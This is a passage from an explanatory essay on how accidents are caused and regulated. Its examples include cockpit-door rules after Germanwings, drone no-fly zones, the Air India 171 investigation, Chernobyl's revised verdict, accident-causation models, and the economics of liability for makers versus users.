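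A second person in the cockpit gives only limited protection. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain pushed his aircraft down into the sea just short of the runway while the co-pilot pulled against him. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain crashed deliberately even though his co-pilot was beside him. A flight attendant is even less likely than a co-pilot to recover an aircraft, though more likely than someone outside a locked door. The advice also creates a security risk, because it puts an extra person behind the barrier meant to keep people out. German unions representing pilots and cabin crew suggested that the rule could be abolished.

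EASA relaxed its advice in 2016 and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. The Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice the following year. Deliberate crashes are too rare for accident statistics to show whether dropping it made the group's passengers less safe.

European legislators put more weight on the pilots. Rules adopted in 2018 require airlines to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for them, and to give pilots access to a support programme. The rules also provide for random alcohol tests. The pandemic delayed the main requirements until February 2021.

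These rules probably would not have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot. He had passed tests of personality and interpersonal skills when Lufthansa selected him in 2008, before his first depression. Germanwings pilots also had access to peer support, but the BEA found no record that he used it. The rules are more likely to help pilots with common problems, such as drinking or milder depression, who are well enough to ask for help.

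### Whether the doors were worth the money

When the FAA issued its door rule, it estimated that American airlines would pay $12,000 to $17,000 per aircraft, or $107 million to $140 million in total over ten years, including the fuel needed to carry heavier doors. It didn't calculate the benefit, arguing that another attack like September 11 would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. The doors cost more than it expected. Stewart and Mueller give a typical price of $30,000 to $50,000 per door and a ten-year total of $300 million to $500 million.

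They then estimated the cost per life saved. They assumed that without new security measures, an attack on the scale of September 11 would kill 3,000 people in the United States every ten years, or 300 a year on average. They credited checks before boarding with preventing half of these deaths, and divided the other half equally between the doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals (armed officers who travel on some flights). That gives the doors one sixth of 300, or 50 lives a year. With annual costs of $40 million,

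$40 million ÷ 50 = $800,000 per life saved

American regulators usually accept $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so the doors are good value on these assumptions. Air marshals are not, because they cost $900 million a year and travel on at most about a tenth of flights, which reduces their share to five lives a year, at $180 million each. A later comparison, *Terrorism Risks and Cost‐Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013), also found that secondary barriers, which block the way to the cockpit while its door is open, are better value than air marshals. But the barriers, like the doors, defend against attackers in the cabin. The BEA examined one airline's version and concluded that it would not have prevented the Germanwings crash.

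The equal division between the three defences is a guess, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Stewart and Mueller calculate that the doors would still cost less than $10 million per life saved if they prevented only 1.33% of the deaths. The result also depends on the assumed frequency of attacks, and they acknowledge that without September 11 the historical figure would be close to zero. With their other assumptions unchanged, the doors would cost $10 million per life saved if such an attack would happen only once in 125 years. Including economic losses, which they left out, would make the doors look more cost-effective.

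Their calculation counts only the lives the doors save. Two crashes in which a pilot had locked out a colleague, in Namibia and the Alps, killed 183 people in the twelve years after the American deadline, or about 15 a year worldwide. This excludes Malaysia Airlines flight 370, whose disappearance in 2014 has not been explained. Even if the doors caused all of those deaths, which is unlikely, they would have killed far fewer people each year than the 50 Americans they are estimated to save. But if an attack like September 11 would happen only once a century, the doors would save about five American lives a year, and it would no longer be clear that they saved more people than they killed.

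### Small drones

Airlines can choose who flies their aircraft, but almost anyone can buy a small drone. Buyers can use the same type of drone to inspect a power line, search for a missing walker, carry drugs into a prison or disrupt an airport. In December 2018, reported drone sightings near London's Gatwick airport disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 passengers, and the police never identified who was responsible.

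American rules are meant to keep unsuitable people from flying drones, but they aren't very strict. Someone who flies a drone for work must pass a written test and a government security check. Hobbyists need only take a free online test, and they don't have to register a drone that weighs less than 250 grams, partly because it can do less damage.

Since 2024 the FAA has also enforced *remote identification*, which requires most drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position, and the location of the control station or take-off point. Much like a car's number plate, this deters people who are afraid of being caught and helps the police find a careless pilot. It can't stop a flight, and it does less to deter someone who has planned to break the law and expects the police to look for them.

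Built-in no-fly zones can prevent a flight. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the market for civilian drones, introduced them in 2013, although the FAA did not require them. According to Fortune (2015), the drone used satellite positioning to check its location against a map, warned the user near a restricted area and would not enter it.

On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. DJI (2025) explained that it had created the zones when there were few drone rules, to keep pilots from entering restricted airspace by accident. Since then, regulators had drawn up official maps, and remote identification had made enforcement much easier. The change put control "back in the hands of the drone operators", who bear final legal responsibility. The app now shows the FAA's data instead of DJI's maps, and pilots need the FAA's permission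 to fly in restricted areas.

This argument has some merit. A lock on a drone also stops the fire brigade or a surveyor with permission to fly, who must then ask a private company to unlock their own drone. And a malicious user can choose a drone without a lock, just as car thieves turned to cars without steering locks.

But the zones mainly protected against carelessness, where DJI's argument is weaker. A warning works only if the pilot heeds it, and enforcement comes after the drone has flown somewhere dangerous. DroneXL (2025) reported that DJI's change of approach moved more responsibility to operators, and The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) questioned whether some operators could be trusted to follow the rules. Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, said there was substantial evidence that the locks had made flying safer.

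The Droning Company cited a DJI drone that had just hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The collision shows what a careless pilot can do, but it isn't evidence against DJI's decision, because it happened on January 9, four days before the American change. Whatever locks DJI had at the time didn't prevent it.

Europe may offer better evidence because DJI removed the locks there in stages. It removed them in Britain and several EU countries, including France and Germany, in January 2024, in three more EU countries that June, and in the rest of the EU in January 2025. If the locks had prevented many incursions, reports of drones in restricted airspace should have risen in the first group before they rose elsewhere. DJI's announcement includes no figures on such reports.

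### Flights beyond visual range

American drone pilots must normally keep the aircraft in sight, which rules out most long-distance deliveries unless the FAA grants an exemption. In August 2025 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight that would cover both the drone and the organisation that operates it. According to Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, drones would need remote identification and a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, and operators would need certification. The proposal also includes security vetting for people in key positions.

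The rule is late. The president had asked for a final version by February 2026, but in late January the FAA reopened the comment period, mainly to ask how drones should detect crewed aircraft and which aircraft should give way. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026), a transport department official said the department had wanted to avoid tying the rule to technology that might soon be outdated. He expected the final rule to be much like the published proposal. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the White House's regulatory office has been reviewing the rule since July 10, and that the FAA's legal deadline is December 7, 2026.

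## Why a disaster can seldom be put down to one cause

Accidents don't always fit just one of the four causes. The Colgan crash, for instance, involved a poor airspeed display as well as the pilots' mistakes. Investigators may also not know for a long time which cause applies, and sometimes they change their minds.

### Air India flight 171

On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed about half a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) is leading the investigation.

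The AAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2025) reconstructs the flight from recorder data. A few seconds after lift-off, the two fuel control switches changed from "run" to "cutoff", about a second apart, and both engines lost power. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. The AAIB did not identify the speakers. About ten seconds after the cutoff, the first switch returned to "run", and the second followed four seconds later. Both engines relit and one began to recover, but the aircraft was too low to avoid crashing. Investigators found both switches in the "run" position in the wreckage.

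The AAIB did not say why the switches changed position. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) stressed that the preliminary report "does not contain any conclusion".

An earlier warning about the switches complicates the case. Each switch has a lock, so a pilot must lift it before moving it. The FAA's *Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin* (2018) told airlines that some Boeing 737s had switches with the lock disengaged, so a pilot could move them by accident. It listed the 787 among the models with a similar design and recommended a simple check on the ground. But the FAA did not consider the problem an unsafe condition, so the check was voluntary, and Air India did not carry it out. The airline had replaced the unit containing the switches in 2019 and 2023 for unrelated reasons, and the AAIB found no reports of a switch defect on the aircraft since 2023.

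The known facts leave several explanations open, and they fall under different causes:

| Possible explanation | Type of cause | What it would still have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot cut off the fuel on purpose | Malicious operation | Who did it and why |
| A pilot moved the switches by mistake | Negligence, or a design that makes misuse easy | How someone made the same mistake twice in about a second |
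| The locks were disengaged and something knocked the switches | Design flaw or poor maintenance | What moved both of them |
| An electrical fault changed the signals or the fuel supply | Design flaw or poor maintenance | Why both switches registered "cutoff", and why one pilot thought the other had done it |

US officials have argued that the switches were not faulty. In July 2025 the FAA told other regulators that it still did not consider the locks unsafe, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said with high confidence that a mechanical problem with the fuel control unit did not appear to be the cause, according to Flying's *FAA's Bedford Rules Out Mechanical Problem With Fuel Switches*. The FAA knows the design well, but it also approved the aircraft and chose not to make the 2018 check compulsory, so it isn't a neutral party.

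The Federation of Indian Pilots has asked the AAIB to examine the aircraft more closely. In a letter of November 30, 2026, quoted in Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*, the federation claimed that the same 787 had a serious electrical fire in January 2022. It asked whether anyone had found and fixed the underlying fault, but said it was not suggesting that the incident necessarily contributed to the crash. The federation represents pilots, so it has an interest too.

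In February 2026 a pilot reported that a fuel switch on another Air India 787 would not stay locked in "run". Boeing examined that switch and found nothing abnormal, according to Hindustan Times' *No abnormality found in fuel control switch of Boeing 787 fleet* (2026). This result is little evidence about the switches on the aircraft that crashed, though some people may take it as such. SKYbrary's *Preliminary Report, B788 (VT-ANB), vicinity Ahmedabad, India, 2025*, a summary on an aviation safety website, reads too much into the cockpit recording. It states that the recording confirms a pilot's action as the origin of the fuel cutoff, which the AAIB has not said.

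On the first anniversary of the crash, the AAIB said it was examining technical, operational, organisational and human factors but gave no findings, according to Rediff's *AI171 crash* (2026). The following month the agency told India's Supreme Court that it had conducted a "psychological autopsy", a study of a dead person's state of mind. Investigators can do this to rule out an explanation as well as to support one. On November 18 the government told the court that the investigation was nearly finished, according to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026). The captain's father has asked the court for an independent inquiry. At the start of December 2026, the final report had no publication date and there was still no official finding on the cause.

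### Chernobyl's two verdicts

A finished investigation can also be wrong about the cause. On April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until diesel generators started. The reactor ran out of control and exploded.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, published its first report, INSAG-1, that September. INSAG-1 mainly blamed the operators for errors and rule violations, though it acknowledged that features of the reactor had made the consequences worse. INSAG relied heavily on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna. The leader of their delegation came from the Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for this type of reactor.

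By 1992 INSAG had two new Soviet studies of the Chernobyl accident, one of them by a commission of the nuclear safety regulator. Its revised report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Three pieces of evidence were particularly important.

The first concerned the emergency shutdown system. Each control rod at Chernobyl had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod dropped from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so for the first few seconds the shutdown system could speed up the reaction there. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, power surged within seconds. INSAG now thought this effect may have been decisive. Engineers had measured it at another plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected the rods at Chernobyl, and the operating instructions did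 not include the precautions the designer had recommended.

The Soviet experts had also wrongly said that the rules forbade running the reactor for long at under 700 megawatts. The procedures also allowed the operators to disable an automatic shutdown signal from the turbines, though INSAG-1 had treated this as a violation.

The operators did break the rule on the minimum control rod capacity to keep in the core. But the instructions presented the rule as a way of keeping power evenly distributed, and did not explain that breaking it could make the shutdown system dangerous. The operators also had no convenient display of this capacity.

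INSAG still criticised the operators for carrying on with the test at much lower power than planned, and considered human error a major element in the accident. But it traced the accident to a poor *safety culture* (the priority that people and organisations give to safety) among Soviet designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

Soviet engineers began modifying the remaining reactors of this type, including their control rods and fuel, years before INSAG revised its report. If other governments had simply accepted the original report, they might have concluded that better operators would make these reactors safe.

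### What "pilot error" percentages count

The share of air accidents attributed to pilot error, usually given as 70 or 80%, comes from real accident records but depends heavily on the rules for classifying them.

Boeing used to assign each accident one primary cause in its annual accident summary. It named the flight crew as the primary cause of 55% of crashes that destroyed an airliner between 1996 and 2005, excluding those whose cause was unknown. Excluding unexplained accidents can raise the crew's share considerably. In an invented example, if investigators blame the crew for 41 of 100 accidents and cannot explain 25, the crew's share is 41% of all accidents but 55% of the explained ones.

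Other counts include every accident in which an error played any part. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who developed a widely used system for classifying human error, wrote in 2000 that human error had been implicated in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents. Human error can include mistakes by mechanics and controllers, so this figure is not the share of accidents caused by pilots. The NTSB's annual reviews have also counted an accident under every category that investigators cited, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

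A better response by the crew might have prevented each of five crashes covered earlier: Colgan, Lion Air, Asiana, Air France 447 and the American Airlines crash near Cali. A better design might also have prevented each of them. Someone could therefore truthfully attribute all five to pilot error or all five to design error, depending on which question they asked.

A rule that picks one primary cause tends to pick the pilot, because pilots are usually the last people who could have prevented a crash. But being last doesn't make an act more important. If a crash needed both a false sensor reading and a wrong response, removing either would have prevented the crash. Pilots also have to deal with whatever the designers and mechanics missed, so an earlier failure is often recorded as a pilot's failure to cope with it. Accident statistics omit the flights on which pilots coped, such as when a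 crew landed the Lion Air aircraft safely the day before it crashed.

The percentages are still useful for deciding what to investigate. If crews keep misjudging their speed, something clearly needs fixing, but the figures alone don't show whether it is the pilots' training or the display.

### Layers of defence and loops of control

The best-known account of how causes combine comes from the British psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990) and later work. He distinguished *active failures*, the mistakes of people in direct contact with the system, from *latent conditions*, weaknesses that managers, designers or regulators have left in it, sometimes for years. An organisation has several layers of defence, such as sound design, training, procedures and alarms. Each has gaps, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the gaps line up and a hazard passes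 through every layer.

Suppose there are four independent layers and each fails to stop a hazard one time in ten. All four then fail together one time in 10,000. If the company cuts costs everywhere and each layer now fails three times in ten, all four fail together 81 times in 10,000. Tripling each layer's failure rate makes the system 81 times more likely to fail. An investigator who looked at one layer at a time could easily miss this increase.

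Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks this picture is too simple for modern systems. In a 2004 paper and in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. People, software and institutions act as controllers that must keep a system within certain limits. Each controller gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of what the system is doing. Accidents happen when the controllers don't enforce the limits, often because a controller's model is wrong.

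An accident can happen without any component failing. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999. When the legs unfolded, the jolt probably produced a signal that the software treated as a landing, so it shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Nobody had made sure that the legs and the software would work safely together. Making either one more reliable would not have helped, because the legs behaved normally and the software followed its instructions.

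Reason and Leveson agree that blaming the last person to act is a mistake, but they disagree about what an investigator should look for instead. Using Reason's model, an investigator looks for missing or weakened defences, so the natural remedy is to repair them or add more. Leveson would also ask how a new defence interacts with the rest of the system, since it may create a hazard of its own. On the Germanwings flight, the reinforced cockpit door worked as designed, but it allowed the co-pilot to lock the captain out and crash the plane.

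For Air India 171, Leveson's approach would start from a requirement that the aircraft must not lose fuel to both engines just after take-off. An investigator could then ask who or what was supposed to enforce that requirement, even before knowing why the fuel switches changed. Software could, for example, block a fuel cutoff to both engines at low altitude. But Boeing's procedure for restarting both engines on its large jets involves moving both switches to "cutoff" and back, so badly designed software could prevent a recovery.

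Critics may have exaggerated the difference between the two approaches. Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson (2014) analysed a train derailment at Grayrigg in England using both Leveson's method and one based on Reason's model. The interactions were clearer in the analysis using Leveson's method, but the findings were more concise in the one based on Reason's model. They concluded that Reason's model was still viable. However, they were explaining a single accident after it had happened. A comparison of how well the two methods predict accidents would be more useful to a regulator.

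### Competitive pressure as a fifth cause

Some accidents involve pressures that would have affected almost anyone in the same position. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue that dividing risks into accidents and misuse puts too much emphasis on the last step before the harm. They add a third category, *structure*, meaning the incentives and surroundings that shape people's choices. One of their historical examples is the growth of European railways, which involved neither a malfunction nor misuse in the ordinary sense. Some historians think the railways made the First World War more likely by giving an advantage to countries that mobilised early.

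The capsizing of the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows how the way a company is run can contribute to a disaster. In March 1987 the ferry left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and 193 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer responsible for checking them had not made sure they were shut. But the captain had no indicator light to show whether the doors were closed, although captains in the fleet had asked for one, and managers had pressed crews to leave early. The official inquiry concluded that a "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom.

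Competition can have a similar effect between companies. If an airline spends more on training than its rivals, it may have to charge higher fares, and passengers can't easily see what the extra money buys. Every airline might prefer that all of them train more, but none wants to go first. A rule that applied to every airline could remove this incentive, but replacing a careless manager would not.

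Structure is probably better understood as something that makes the four causes more likely than as a fifth cause of the same kind. A tight schedule can't crash an aircraft by itself, but it can tire pilots and rush design reviews. Structure is easy to overuse as an explanation because every company faces some pressure. An investigator who cites it should identify a decision that the pressure changed, such as the refusal to fit the ferry's indicator lights.

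### Betting on a cause

Regulators have to write rules before they know what will cause the next accident. If they regulate only makers or only operators, they are betting that the cause will lie with the group they regulate.

Regulating only makers or only operators can be reasonable, because if an accident requires both a weak design and an operator's mistake, eliminating either will prevent it. But rules rarely eliminate either completely. Suppose that rules for makers prevent 90% of the relevant design weaknesses, and rules for operators independently prevent 90% of the mistakes. One set of rules leaves 10% of the accidents, while both together leave only 1%.

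Regulating only the design or only the operator looks like a worse bet if either can cause an accident alone. Suppose half of accidents come from design and half from operators, and rules prevent 90% of the accidents on the side they cover. Rules for one side then leave 55% of accidents, while rules for both leave 10%. A regulator who knows that almost all the risk lies on one side can reasonably concentrate there. But investigators had not explained the Air India 171 crash more than seventeen months later, and INSAG took six years to revise its verdict on Chernobyl. Regulators of a new technology will usually know less about what causes its accidents than these investigators did.

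### Who answers for a shared failure

However, when a designer, an airline, a pilot and a regulator share responsibility for a crash, each can blame the others. Political theorists call this the "problem of many hands".

When several people share the fault for a disaster, a court may be unable to convict the company they worked for. In the ferry case, prosecutors charged the operating company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990. English law at the time required a senior person who represented the company to be personally guilty, and the court would not add together the smaller faults of several people. A court can also convict a few people for a disaster that had several causes. A Soviet court convicted six Chernobyl officials and staff in 1987, when the official account still put most of the blame on the operators.

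Accident investigators don't assign blame. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch states that its sole objective is to prevent accidents. Not assigning blame encourages witnesses to be honest, but it leaves courts and regulators to decide who should be held responsible.

Courts and regulators can hold several parties responsible for a disaster without finding a single cause, as long as each party has its own duty. Under a 2007 British law, an organisation can be guilty of manslaughter if its gross breach of a duty of care causes a death and the way its senior managers ran it played a substantial part in the breach. Duties can also apply before anyone is hurt. Boeing had passed on the reports about the fuel switches, the FAA had issued its advice in the 2018 bulletin, and Air India was free to ignore it. If the locks turn out to have mattered, all three may be able to say that they followed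 the rules. A compulsory check would have given the airline a clear duty, and an inspector could have found out whether it had complied before any crash.

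## Why regulating only the maker or only the user leaves risk

Separate duties make it easier to hold each party responsible, but a regulator also needs to know how much risk remains if only one party has duties. That depends on how common each of the four causes is and how well each set of rules works against it. Both are hard to measure, so the model below uses invented numbers to show how they combine.

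### Four causes and two sets of rules

Suppose a system with no safety rules has ten disasters per million hours of use. Malicious operators cause one and negligent operators cause four. Design flaws account for three, and designs that make misuse easy account for two. The regulator can adopt operator rules, such as licences and rest limits, design rules, such as certification, or both.

Each set of rules fails to prevent some fraction of the disasters from each cause. Operator rules, for example, fail to prevent a quarter of the disasters caused by negligence and all of those caused by design flaws, because licensing a pilot doesn't fix flaws in the aircraft.

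| Cause | No rules | Operator rules only | Design rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious operation | 1 | 0.5 (× 0.5) | 0.9 (× 0.9) | 0.45 |
| Negligence | 4 | 1.0 (× 0.25) | 3.0 (× 0.75) | 0.75 |
| Design flaw | 3 | 3.0 (× 1) | 0.3 (× 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Design that makes misuse easy | 2 | 1.5 (× 0.75) | 0.4 (× 0.2) | 0.3 |
| Total | 10 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Making one set of rules stricter helps only up to a point. Even if operator rules eliminated malice and negligence, the two kinds of design problem would still produce 4.5 disasters. If design rules eliminated both design problems, malice and negligence would still produce 3.9. Either total is more than twice the 1.8 that remains when two quite imperfect sets of rules are combined.

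The last column assumes that the two sets work independently. In practice they may overlap, because an alarm may mostly save crews whom better training would have saved anyway. In the extreme case, only the more effective set helps against each cause, and 2.2 disasters remain, which is still less than half the number that remain with either set alone. Worse, one set may undermine the other, for instance if pilots become careless because they trust the automatic protection.

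Using only one set of rules can still be the better choice. Suppose each disaster costs $100 million. Operator rules alone prevent four disasters, saving $400 million. Once design rules are in place, operator rules prevent only 2.8 more, saving $280 million. If operator rules cost $300 million, they are worth having on their own but not in addition to design rules.

The same is true when one cause dominates. If design flaws caused nine of the ten disasters and negligence caused the tenth, adding operator rules to design rules would prevent only about half a disaster more.

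### How much care each side should take

Economists who study accident law start from the cost of being careful. Let *x* be what the maker spends on safety, *y* what it costs the user to take care, *H* the size of the harm, and *p* the probability of harm, which falls as either side takes more care. The aim is to minimise the total cost to society:

x + y + p(x, y)H

Suppose a product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm, an expected cost of $10,000. A safety feature would cost the maker $2,000 and prevent 60% of the accidents. Careful use would cost the user $1,500 and prevent half of them. (These figures are also invented.)

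| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Maker only | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| User only | $1,500 | $5,000 | $6,500 |
| Both | $3,500 | $2,000 | $5,500 |

Here both should take care. If the safety feature cost $4,000 instead, the best total would be $6,500, with only the user taking care.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularized a simpler idea, placing the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can avoid it at the lowest cost. This is a good rule when either party could prevent the accident entirely. Shavell's survey of the economics, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), points out that the idea relies on this assumption. In the example above, careful use is the cheaper precaution, but relying on the user alone costs society $1,000 more than having both sides take care.

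Courts influence care mainly by deciding who pays after an accident. If the maker always compensates an injured user in full, the user has no financial reason to be careful. Courts can correct this by refusing compensation to careless users, or by making the maker pay only if it was negligent. In Shavell's model, either approach leads both sides to take the right amount of care if the courts set the standards of care correctly. To do so, courts need to know how each side's precautions affect the risk, and the experts in a lawsuit often disagree about this.

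Even then, liability doesn't control how much people use a product. A pilot who can count on compensation as long as he flies carefully has too little reason to fly less often.

### Users who cannot pay

Liability also depends on people being able to pay for the harm they cause. If a user with $1 million in assets causes $1 billion of harm, a court can take at most $1 million, a thousandth of the damage.

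Suppose a precaution costing $5,000 a year would cut the annual probability of this disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It would prevent $50,000 of expected harm each year, ten times its cost. But the user is what economists call *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay for all the harm, so the precaution would reduce the damages they can expect to pay by only $50 a year. A user who thought only about money would not buy it.

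In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) examine who should pay when a product's user harms someone else. In their basic model, the market is competitive and buyers can see how safe each product is. They find that if users can pay for all the harm they do, the law should hold only users liable. Users will then be careful, and will also pay extra for a safer product because it reduces the damages they expect to owe. Makers will therefore build in the right amount of safety.

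This approach fails when users are judgment-proof. They take too little care, buy too much of the product and won't pay for safety features that protect other people. Hay and Spier propose that the user should pay as much as possible and the maker should pay the rest. In the example, the maker would owe $999 million. It would then have reason to make the product safer, and the price would rise to cover the expected harm. But the user would still risk only $1 million, and so would take too little care. Much the same problem arises with a rich user who probably won't be caught.

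Makers' liability can also drive away harmless customers. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of buyers do no harm and value the product at $12.99, while the other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. The average harm is $3 per buyer, so a maker who has to pay for it must charge $13. At that price the harmless buyers all leave. Only the harmful buyers remain, so the maker has to charge $310, which they are still willing to pay. For every hundred potential buyers, society loses about $296 of benefit and prevents no harm.

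This happens because the maker can't tell the two groups apart. If a licensing authority could identify and exclude the harmful 1%, everyone else could buy the product for $10. Real licensing is much less accurate, but the example shows how a rule for users can make up for a weakness in makers' liability.

A maker may be judgment-proof as well. If it is worth $200 million, it can't pay $999 million in damages either, so it has too little reason to spend money on safety. Compulsory insurance would help pay the victims, but an insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones will charge them all the same premium.

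This is part of the case for regulating in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four points:

- whether the regulator or the parties know more about the risk;
- whether the parties could pay for the harm;
- whether anyone would sue them;
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability works best when makers and users understand the risk better than officials do, and worst when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for or victims can't show who caused it. Shavell concludes that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

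But regulators lack information too. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulation can set a minimum standard, and the threat of a lawsuit gives makers a reason to address further dangers they know about.

### The 1994 law on older aircraft

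An American law on small aircraft gives unusual evidence of how users behave when makers stop being liable. By the early 1990s, American production of small aircraft had collapsed. The industry blamed lawsuits, because makers could be sued over aircraft built decades earlier. Its payments on liability claims rose from $24 million in 1977 to more than $200 million in 1985, according to *Planes, claims and automobiles* (Works in Progress, 2022).

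The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* bars most lawsuits against an aircraft's maker more than 18 years after the aircraft was first delivered. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not on scheduled passenger flights. Each replacement part has its own 18-year period.

The law has exceptions. People who were not on board, such as someone hurt on the ground, can still sue the maker. A maker also loses its protection from lawsuits if it knowingly misled the FAA about a safety matter that contributed to the accident.

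When President Clinton signed the law, he called it "a job-creating and job-restoring measure" (Clinton, 1994, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Making flying safer was not its main purpose.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the law to study *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. A change in liability usually affects both makers and users, so researchers can't easily tell which of them caused any change in accidents. But makers had designed and built these aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. In the formula above, *x* was almost constant, so a change in accidents would mostly reflect what owners and pilots did.

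Helland and Tabarrok found that ending makers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). An earlier draft, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), gives more detail on the method and an estimate of about 11%. For the draft, they followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared aircraft over 18 years old with younger ones before and after the law changed. They adjusted for age, model, year of manufacture and trends that affected all aircraft.

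The draft includes several checks:

- For aircraft that turned 18 after 1994, the probability of an accident fell by a similar amount, about 12%.
- When the researchers pretended that the law had passed in 1987, they found no fall, so the result probably isn't just something that happens when aircraft turn 18.
- When they compared only 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft, they found a fall of about 15%, but this could have been due to chance.

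### What owners did differently

Owners retired some older aircraft, and pilots flew less at night, when accidents are more often fatal. In the draft, the share of hours flown at night fell by about two thirds, though it was already small.

Habits such as wearing seat belts were harder to study because the only records came from accidents, which careful pilots are less likely to have. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators had blamed on the weather alone. Bad weather can cause accidents for careful and careless pilots alike, so these should give a fairer sample. In these accidents, crews of aircraft no longer covered by a right to sue were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and their aircraft were more likely to have been inspected in the past year.

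This is good evidence that users respond to liability, even when their own lives are already at risk. But some of the improvement came from flying less or avoiding certain flights. The study measured accidents per aircraft per year, so an owner who left the aircraft in its hangar counted as safer. Flying less did prevent accidents, but the owner also lost the value of those flights.

The effect on serious accidents is less certain. In the draft, only minor accidents fell, and the researchers thought the estimated fall of nearly 100% was too large to rely on heavily. A smaller effect on serious crashes would make sense, because pilots already have strong reasons to avoid them. However, Tabarrok's summary of the published paper reports notable falls in both minor and major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure.

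The study shows that owners and pilots could prevent some accidents, but it doesn't quite establish that they are the "least cost avoiders", as Marginal Revolution describes them. The researchers could not estimate what the extra precautions cost, and they did not compare that cost with the cost of better design. Pilots' associations did lobby for the law, which suggests that they valued cheaper and more plentiful aircraft more than the right to sue.

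The result also doesn't show that makers need no liability. The study held design nearly constant, so it doesn't show how makers would design new aircraft if they were never liable. The people who lost the right to sue were mostly those on board, who already had reason to protect themselves. A user who endangers only strangers might react differently. About 86% of the accidents still happened, so users' extra care was no substitute for other safeguards. Helland and Tabarrok caution that aviation is heavily regulated and that its users have a lot of safety information, so the result may not apply to other products.

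Makers' liability can also affect safety through prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that rising liability costs made new small aircraft more expensive and reduced their sales by 90%, which left pilots flying older ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some people to buy aircraft to assemble at home, which have more accidents.

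The effect of an older fleet is plausible, but liability may not be the only reason the fleet aged. Works in Progress notes that aircraft sales began to fall sharply in 1980, several years before insurance costs jumped. Fuel had become expensive, the economy was in recession, and the market was full of cheap used aircraft. Sales of recreational vehicles also collapsed at about that time, although their makers did not face the aircraft lawsuits.

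### What courts expect of makers

American courts once let most injured people sue only the business that had sold them the product. During the twentieth century, courts extended liability to makers, and from the 1960s many states adopted *strict liability*, under which a maker must pay for harm from a defective product even if the maker was not negligent. A product can be defective because of its design, its warnings or a manufacturing mistake.

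The maker's duty extends to some kinds of misuse. A product's design is generally defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and makers can foresee that people will make mistakes. AVweb explains that, under a test many states copied from California, the jury in an aviation case asks whether a safer design was mechanically feasible when the maker sold the aircraft. The jury may also consider whether that design would have cost too much or created dangers of its own.

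Car makers have a duty to plan for crashes that drivers cause. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove a steering column into a driver's head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to make a car safe in a collision, since cars aren't intended for colliding. A federal appeals court disagreed because collisions are foreseeable. Under this principle, called *crashworthiness*, the maker pays for the additional injury that the poor design caused, and the person whose negligence caused the crash can be held liable in the same case.

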